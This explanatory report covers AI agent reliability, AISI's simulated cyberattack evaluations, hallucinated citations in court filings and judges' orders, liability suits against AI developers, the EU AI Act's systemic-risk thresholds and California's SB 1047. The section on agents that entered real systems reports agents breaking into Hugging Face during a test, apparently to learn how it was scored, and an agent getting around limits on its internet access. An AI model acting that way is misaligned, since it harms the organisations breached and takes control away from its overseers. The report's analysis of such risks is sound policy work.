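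Both calculations assume independence, meaning that one result doesn't change the chances of the next. Repeated tries often violate this assumption, because whatever made an agent fail once may make it fail again. In a simplified version of GPT-5's results, a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time. The average success rate is 50%, so ten independent tries at that rate would almost guarantee a success. But for a task chosen at random, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is only about 67%, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks that always fail.

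GPT-5 may be able to complete some of the tasks it failed in all six of METR's runs. A model with a 10% chance of success at a task will fail six times in a row about 53% of the time, so six failures don't prove that it can't do the task. An attacker who makes more attempts may therefore succeed at a task that GPT-5 failed in every test run.

Mistakes in a long job aren't independent either. If one 100-step job in ten contains ten mistakes and the others contain none, the average is still one mistake per 100 steps, but 90% of jobs are flawless. An agent can also notice and repair mistakes. If it repaired nine out of ten, it would finish about 90% of 100-step jobs without a lasting mistake, compared with 37% if it repaired none. But if errors become more likely as the record of earlier steps grows, as in the Tower of Hanoi experiments, a short trial will overstate the agent's reliability on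 longer jobs.

Rabanser and colleagues think reliability remains a concern in unattended, high-stakes work until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that handles 100,000 refunds a year would make 100 mistakes at the lower figure and one at the higher. A programmer who reviews an agent's code before using it can accept much lower accuracy, as long as the review catches the mistakes.

### A simulated attack on a company network

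AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

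In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a 30% success rate would require 96.3% accuracy per step, and a 60% rate would require 98.4%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore double the number of completed attacks.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and at 7% an attacker with ten tries would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The difference between three and six successes could also be luck. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which is better evidence of progress because the earlier version had never finished it.

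The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off a security alert had no consequences. In a defended network, a failed first attempt might lead staff to close the gap, which would lower the chances of every later attempt. An attacker willing to rob any company can partly avoid this problem by trying each one once, although defences the companies share could still stop many of the attempts.

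Newer agents are reliable at some tasks. AISI's shorter cyber tasks include six that would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit on computing. Under the same limit, GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and it completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Six tasks are too few for a general conclusion, but they show that agents can already be highly consistent on long, well-defined tasks.

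### Agents that entered real systems

In 2026, AI companies' agents entered outside systems without authorisation. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their cyber abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

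OpenAI paused some of its training in August. In September it stopped another training run after an agent got around limits on its internet access, then paused other work with its most capable models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company also abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. According to Reuters, that model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

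The agents in the July break-ins were capable enough to get into real systems, but their developers could not rely on them to stay within the limits of the test. An accuracy score would not show that an agent was both capable and unreliable, and it might even be higher if the agent completed its task by going outside those limits.

If a company ran an agent 10,000 times and it exceeded its limits in one run out of 1,000, the company should expect about ten violations and would almost certainly see at least one, assuming the runs were independent. But runs can be far from independent. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so counting violations as separate small accidents would have underestimated the size of the worst incident.

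### Whether unreliability makes agents less dangerous

Unreliability offers some protection against plans that require many correct steps and must stay hidden throughout. If one visible mistake would alert the defenders, the 37% calculation favours them. Unreliability offers much less protection when failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed, or when an attacker can move on to another target.

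Unreliability is itself a danger to people who delegate work to agents. Responding to an official request for information on agent security, researchers at Princeton University warned that agents cause harm of widely varying severity even when nobody attacks them. An agent that can delete a database could do so through a single mistake, and a weaker agent with the same access might be more likely to make that mistake. Backups, human approval and limits on access would reduce this risk without any change to the model.

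More reliable agents would help the company with the refunds, but they would also help attackers. When an attack's success rate rises from 30% to 60%, the average number of attempts needed falls from 3.3 to 1.7, which leaves defenders fewer failures to notice. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user didn't intend. A legislator who treats frequent failure as proof that a model is harmless would overlook the attacker who retries and the customer who has given an agent control of the database.

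## Invented citations in court and who answers for them

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, one of Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents. At least six of the decisions cited in the resulting brief did not exist, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. After Avianca and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers filed what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes.

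In June 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 (Castel, 2023). He also made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, enclosing the opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He found bad faith because they had misled the court and kept defending the fake cases when they should have withdrawn them.

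*Mata* is outdated as evidence about models, since the lawyers used an early version of ChatGPT that could not search the web. Its legal reasoning is much less dated, because a lawyer's duty to check a filing doesn't depend on which tool the lawyer used to draft it.

### What the count of cases measures

Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer and data scientist who runs the database, had listed 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company. That is about five new entries a day, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

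The database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes an exception for some rulings whose judges were accused of using AI, even though this wasn't confirmed. He doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. An invented case won't appear if nobody noticed it or if a lawyer withdrew it before the judge wrote about it.

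The total therefore isn't an error rate. Nobody knows how many filings LLMs helped to write, so the rise could come from wider use, closer checking or worse tools. Worse tools seem the least likely explanation, because the leading models have improved so much on tests of factual accuracy. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found, in data up to December 2025, that most decisions don't identify the model, so they can't be used to settle which explanation is right.

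Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in court filings. About 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but they have to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

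People without a lawyer were responsible for 60% of the American cases in that analysis. In Canada the share is 83%, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). These litigants are harder to deter than lawyers, who can lose their licence and are much more likely to have heard of *Mata*.

Penalties vary widely. The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients before it for two years, according to Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026). A federal court in Oregon ordered one lawyer to pay more than $100,000, heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026) reports. In Canada, 77% of 250 cases ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. Sanctions haven't stopped the number of cases from growing. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi,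 wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

### When the judge's order contains the inventions

Eight months later the same court had to deal with a judge's own mistakes. *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* is a challenge to a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July 2025 District Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order that blocked parts of the law. In *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, Robinson (2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case. It also attributed to the law four phrases it doesn't contain, and cited declarations from four people who, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist".

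The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version and removed the original from public view. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that doesn't exist. A local news site had questioned that citation the same month.

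In a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to summarise public information from the case. The court had then published an early draft by mistake, before anyone had done the usual checks. Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and said the errors did not affect his core legal reasoning. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and his staff attach a printed copy of each cited case.

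On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit overturned the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued in August 2025 and sent the case to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith, quoted in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), wrote that Wingate had removed the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. This is a good objection to Wingate's defence, because either the invented facts mattered and the order rested partly on falsehoods, or they didn't and it is hard to see why they were included.

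The ruling also rested on Smith's conclusions that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents and that an objective observer might doubt the court's impartiality. The third judge on the panel joined only the paragraph that overturned the injunction and reassigned the case, so she did not endorse Smith's harsher language. The panel imposed no sanction and didn't decide whether the law is constitutional.

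The teachers, students and parents who brought the case lost their injunction and must start again before a new judge, although they had no part in writing the faulty order. In a similar incident, a state judge in Oklahoma has admitted that he used ChatGPT for research and that one of his orders cited two cases that don't exist, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

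### Legal research tools that retrieve real documents

Perplexity searches for documents before it answers, and so do the research tools that legal publishers sell. *Hallucination-Free?*, by Varun Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested such tools. It was released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. The researchers put more than 200 questions to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without retrieval.

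Some questions asked for ordinary research, while others concerned a particular state, a recent change in the law or a simple fact about a case. Still others contained a false premise, such as one asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, when she had joined the majority. The researchers marked the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or the facts, or if it cited a source that didn't support it.

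UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The rate was 17% for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and 33% for Westlaw. GPT-4's rate was 43%, so retrieval helped, but far less than some of the publishers' advertising had promised. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with about 65% of its answers fully correct. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely, mainly because it gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60% of the questions.

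These figures come from testing 2024 products on questions that the researchers had partly designed to be difficult, so they aren't a reliable guide to the error rate of today's tools. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal tools and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on about 200 research questions, and all four systems scored somewhat higher than the lawyers. That test didn't include the Lexis or Westlaw products or measure hallucination in the same way, so it doesn't show how much those products have improved.

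A tool that searches a legal database is less likely to invent a case, but it can still misdescribe a real one, and a lawyer who only checks that each citation exists will miss that error.

### Suing the company behind the model

So far, the penalties have fallen on the people who relied on the output. Several plaintiffs have tried to hold the company that supplied it responsible, with mixed results.

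In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that the suit accused the American radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon established that the suit had nothing to do with Walters and published nothing, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because he had seen ChatGPT's warnings about its limits and had not believed the output. Walters also couldn't show that OpenAI had been careless, let alone that it had known the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, which American law requires when the plaintiff is a public figure. He also admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

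The facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI, so the ruling doesn't mean developers are safe from such claims. A plaintiff whose customers believed the output would have a better case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers had cancelled contracts after Google's AI-written search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Meta avoided a ruling by settling with the activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the attack on the US Capitol.

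A German court took a stricter view. Campact, a campaign group funded by donations, went to court after xAI's chatbot Grok posted on X that the group received taxpayers' money. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary order for xAI to stop spreading the claim. It treated the post as xAI's own statement even though a machine had generated it. But Walters wanted damages, for which he had to prove fault, whereas Campact asked only for an order against repeating a falsehood, which German law grants without proof of fault.

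In January 2026, Chinese media reported that the Hangzhou Internet Court had decided what they called the country's first case about AI hallucination. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university's campuses. When he objected, it said the information was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the company that provided the chatbot for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that a chatbot isn't a legal person and can't make promises, and that the company had not adopted the chatbot's offer as its own. It also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault. He failed because the company had warned users about errors and had taken reasonable steps to reduce them, including retrieval. He also hadn't shown that the wrong answer caused him any loss.

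A Canadian tribunal had reached the opposite result in 2024, in a case about Air Canada's customer service chatbot. The chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, because a company has to take reasonable care that the information on its website is accurate. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the passenger bought his ticket relying on what the airline told him about its own fares, while the Chinese user had no comparable loss.

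### Complaints about inaccurate personal data

European privacy law offers another route. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. The Austrian privacy group noyb used these rules against OpenAI in April 2024, after ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date.

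In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted murderer of two of his sons, alongside his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Later versions searched the web and no longer produced the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. It also argued that a warning about possible mistakes can't excuse a breach of the accuracy rule.

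Neither complaint had led to a published ruling by the end of 2025. If noyb is right, Walters's main difficulties would not arise in Europe, since the accuracy rule doesn't require that anyone believed the falsehood or lost money because of it. But the rule is hard to apply to an LLM. An employee can correct a birthday in a customer database by editing one field, whereas in an LLM the birthday may be spread across billions of weights, or the model may have guessed it, for the reasons Kalai and colleagues gave.

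### Duties that need no theory of the model

None of these courts had to decide whether an LLM reasons, understands or has a world model. Castel asked whether the cases existed and whether the lawyers had checked. The Georgia court asked how a reader would take the statement, how careful OpenAI had been and what Walters had lost. Even when state of mind matters, as it does for bad faith, courts examine that of the lawyers or the company's staff. Arguing that ChatGPT understands aviation law perfectly would not have helped Mata's lawyers, because the six decisions didn't exist.

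This makes such rules durable. They apply to a model from 2023 and to one released next week, and nobody has to measure the model's capability first. They also allow for better tools, since a lawyer whose software makes fewer mistakes will have fewer to answer for.

The courts' treatment of warnings is a weakness. In Georgia and Hangzhou a warning helped the company's defence, and adding a line of text under the chat window costs far less than building a more accurate model. If courts give these warnings too much weight, developers will have less reason to reduce errors, and those errors will harm the users who believe the answers and the people the answers describe.

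### Harms that nobody notices or nobody can pay for

Courts are unusually good at finding false statements because the opposing side gains by exposing mistakes and anyone can look up whether a case exists. Even so, the invented *Cousins* decision remained after a round of corrections. When an LLM screens job applicants or summarises medical notes, often nobody has both a reason to check the output and the information to do it. For example, a rejected applicant can't sue over a degree missing from the summary of her CV if she never learns it was left out.

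A low chance of being caught also weakens deterrence. If courts caught one invented citation in 20 and fined each offender $5,000, the expected fine would be only $250, perhaps less than the lawyer saved by not checking. The fine would have to be $100,000 to bring the expected fine up to $5,000. Courts can fine a law firm that much, but can hardly do so to a tenant representing himself.

Other harms are too large for liability to cover. If a company with $1 billion in assets and insurance causes $50 billion in damage, the victims will recover at most 2% of their losses. The company also has little financial reason to prevent the other 98%, because bankruptcy caps what it can lose. Compensation also comes only after the harm, which is tolerable for a cancelled solar contract or a bereavement fare but not for a disaster that kills the people who would have received it.

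## How the EU's AI Act decides which models are highly capable

Unlike liability rules, the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires some developers to look for dangers before they release a model. Whether a developer must do this depends mainly on how capable its models are. The European Commission enforces these rules.

### What makes a model general-purpose

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose, because no practical list could cover all the tasks that make it so. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

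The Commission allows exceptions on both sides of the compute threshold. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is the only task it performs competently. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks. A developer could therefore avoid these rules by showing that its model is competent at only a few tasks, though no developer of a leading chatbot could credibly claim that.

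Companies that put a model on the market, which the Act calls providers, must give technical documentation to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

### A standard that moves with the frontier

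Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities only by comparison with "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition doesn't mention reasoning or understanding, and it sets no fixed level of ability, so the most advanced models meet it however weak or strong they are.

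A model can therefore lose its high-impact status without changing, because its competitors have improved. This is a weakness if the danger depends on what a model can do rather than on its rank. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and it will still be able to do that when dozens of models are better. The best argument for a relative standard is that defenders will also have better tools by then, but their defences may not keep up.

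Comparing every new model with the most advanced ones would take a lot of testing, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion weights crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The total counted toward the threshold also includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Developers can estimate this total before training ends, which is an advantage over benchmark scores, but the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

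The threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP, while the most advanced models, which it is meant to identify, keep improving. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for providers, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk obligations. They warned in July 2025 that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, most of which could hardly be among the most advanced. The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

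The Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether a model below the threshold qualifies. These include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and private users, the kinds of input and output, how autonomously the model can act, and the tools it can use. A model that is less capable than the leading ones could therefore qualify if a large part of the economy depends on it. Including tools makes sense because they can change what a model achieves, as running code did for GPT-5.6 Sol on Koplow and colleagues' long tasks.

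### How a provider can contest the classification

*Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model has high-impact capabilities, or once it becomes known that the model will have them. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support. If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider can request a reassessment, but only after at least six months and for new reasons.

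A provider whose model used a lot of compute but is much less capable than the leading models would seem to have a good case that the model doesn't pose systemic risks, because the Act treats those risks as specific to the most advanced models. Unreliability is a weaker argument. Even if a model completes a network attack in only 30% of attempts, an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The provider would have to show that the failures prevent the harm, for example because one mistake would always alert the defenders.

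### One score from several benchmarks

Article 51 also allows the Commission to assess capabilities directly, with benchmarks and other technical tools. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a way to do this. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but does not represent the Commission's position.

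The researchers combine several benchmark results into one number. They start with many models' scores on each benchmark and rescale them so that all the benchmarks have the same average and spread. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the researchers interpret this combination as general capability. Under this method, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its combined score reaches that of a chosen reference model.

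The researchers tried this on 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and GPQA-diamond has questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval tests programming. To get a model's combined score, the researchers wrote each result as a fraction, multiplied it by a factor (3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval), added the four products and subtracted 5.25.

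The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the table illustrates the method and is no guide to current systems:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79% | 66% | 95% | 97% | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71% | 45% | 60% | 82% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 42% | 56% | 87% | 0.94 |
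| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% | 36% | 45% | 83% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 7% | 27% | 23% | −2.66 |

Nine of the 33 models qualify as highly capable if GPT-4o is the reference model, and Mistral Large narrowly misses. Only two would qualify if the reference were o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o only as an example, and considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic by July 2025. They leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, since statistics can't determine how many models the law should cover.

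The ranking shows one problem with relying on compute. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion weights and scored higher than a Llama model with 405 billion. Unless Qwen's developers used more than five times as much training data, they also used less compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that data quality can greatly affect a model's capability, but a FLOP count doesn't measure it.

The combined score accounted for 69% of the variation in the results, and leaving out any one benchmark changed the ranking only slightly. After rescaling, the four benchmarks had almost equal weight, so a simple average would have ranked the models in much the same way. The researchers acknowledge this and offer a simpler version for regulators who want one. Either way, a single number hides differences between skills, such as when a model is good at programming but weak at science.

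Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Their full list includes SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming agents. In February 2026, less than five months after the study came out, OpenAI reported that this benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, partly because leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

### What the score would miss

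Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that providers can test their own models, but public questions are more likely to end up in training data. Correct answers may then come from memory, as they often did with the riddles that Fascendini and colleagues altered. A model that relied on memory would score too high, and its provider might have obligations it shouldn't have. It would be more serious if the reference model scored too high, because that would raise the threshold for all models. A model with the same real ability that hadn't seen the questions would then fall below it. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest hidden test questions as a safeguard.

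The proposed procedure would not show how consistently a model answers, because it uses one run of MMLU-Pro and the average of three runs of each of the other three benchmarks. Suppose two models both average 70%. One answers the same 70% of the questions correctly in every run, while the other has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly in any run. Over three runs, the second model would give a mixture of right and wrong answers to about 63% of the questions (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³), and the first to none. Testers could publish this percentage alongside the average without extra runs.

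Leaving reliability out was partly deliberate. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest choosing benchmarks that measure general capabilities rather than "specific failure modes or propensities", and the legal definition they were applying concerns capabilities. But an average doesn't measure the most a model can do either. A model that solves a problem in one run out of three gets only a third of the credit.

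DeepSeek-R1's score shows that a test can also underrate a model. The model came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. The researchers list this among the known faults of their trial. To save money, they propose dropping any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek-R1 got 50%, so a fault in the test would have ended its assessment at the first step. A provider might even want its model to fail. To guard against this, the researchers rely on the damage a low score would do to the provider's reputation, whistleblowers, and repeat tests by the regulator.

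### Where the Act deals with reliability

Providers can follow the code of practice to meet their obligations, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can also comply by other means. Under the code's safety chapter, providers looking for systemic risks should consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. The listed propensities include "lack of performance reliability", a tendency to hallucinate and misalignment with human intent.

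Unreliability can make a capable model more dangerous. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems are an example of the last. It also requires testers to get the best performance they can out of a model, with at least as much skill as the attackers they are worried about. The result is closer to what a determined attacker would find than an average over three runs.

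However, the chapter covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. An old, cheap model that invents drug doses in a hospital could cause serious harm without posing a systemic risk in this sense. Mistakes in ordinary use fall mainly under a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems such as tools for screening job applicants and safety components of certain products. The obligations there depend on the system's purpose, not its model's capability.

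Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, for example through backup systems. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. These requirements address the worries of LLM critics much more directly than Article 51 does.

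The article doesn't give a figure for what is appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models. "Consistently" is also open to interpretation. A screening tool could rank the same applicant first in one run and tenth in the next, yet have the same average accuracy from year to year. Someone would have to decide whether the Act requires stable averages or stable answers. A declared accuracy of 95% wouldn't show whether the tool gives stable answers, or whether its mistakes affect applicants at random or always the same group.

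### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives delays as the reason: the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would oversee them. The table combines the original dates, from the European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus, with the new ones reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026):

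| Rules for | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models released from August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Systems that are high-risk because of their use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Enforcement will take expertise, and the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

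The delay leaves a gap of more than a year. The developer of a leading model already has to look for systemic risks, but a company that uses the same model to screen job applicants doesn't have to meet Article 15 until December 2027. Data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime, but neither sets a general standard for how consistently such a system must work.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

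In a budget speech in May 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning "next year". That November, more than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* reports that the letter traced the forecast to remarks by technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The signatories saw these remarks as marketing and wanted the Commission to seek impartial scientific evidence. The letter later gained more than 200 signatures.

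A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI within a year. The spokesperson said progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, so plans had to stay flexible and allow for different scenarios. This is a reasonable way to plan, but the speech made a stronger claim. The reply also doesn't explain why the Commission relied on people who profit when governments expect rapid progress.

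The executives' financial interest is a good reason to check their forecasts, but it doesn't make the forecasts false. The signatories argued that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, but by then experimental models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was at least evidence of rapid progress in one kind of reasoning. In 2026, models proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, yet Claude Opus 4.6, answering without extended thinking, did far worse than people on the altered riddles. The claim that models are "approaching human reasoning" is too vague for either result to confirm or refute.

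Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, are more concerned about the effects on policy. They object that the Commission's AI Continent plan expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and that a related strategy encourages organisations to consider AI in every policy or strategic decision. The EU also wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. New data centres will need electricity whether or not the forecast is right, but its accuracy affects how much Europe might gain in return.

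None of the Act's obligations depends on who was right about human reasoning. Providers of the most advanced models have to assess systemic risks whether those models reason like people or don't really reason at all, and Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness from a job-screening tool in either case. The Commission comes closest to taking a side in its guidelines, where it writes that models trained to generate language can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason". Removing "reason" would not change the classification, because the guidelines focus on language models for the wide range of tasks they can perform.

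Forecasts matter more for the decisions the Act leaves open, such as when to change the 10²⁵ threshold and how many specialists to hire. If the Commission raises the threshold too slowly, it will spend its time on models far behind the leaders, but if it moves too quickly, it may stop supervising models that can still do serious harm.

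## California's SB 1047 and the argument that models are too weak to regulate

In August 2024, the month the EU's AI Act came into force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Like the EU's act, it singled out the largest models. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Only some of the critics' objections depended on the claim that AI models were too weak to do serious harm.

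### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also applied to a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, stressed that these limits would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Meta had reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of that summer, so the bill applied mainly to models that companies had not yet released.

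The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A harm didn't count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere.

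Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm or materially help someone else to cause one. The bill would have banned release if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

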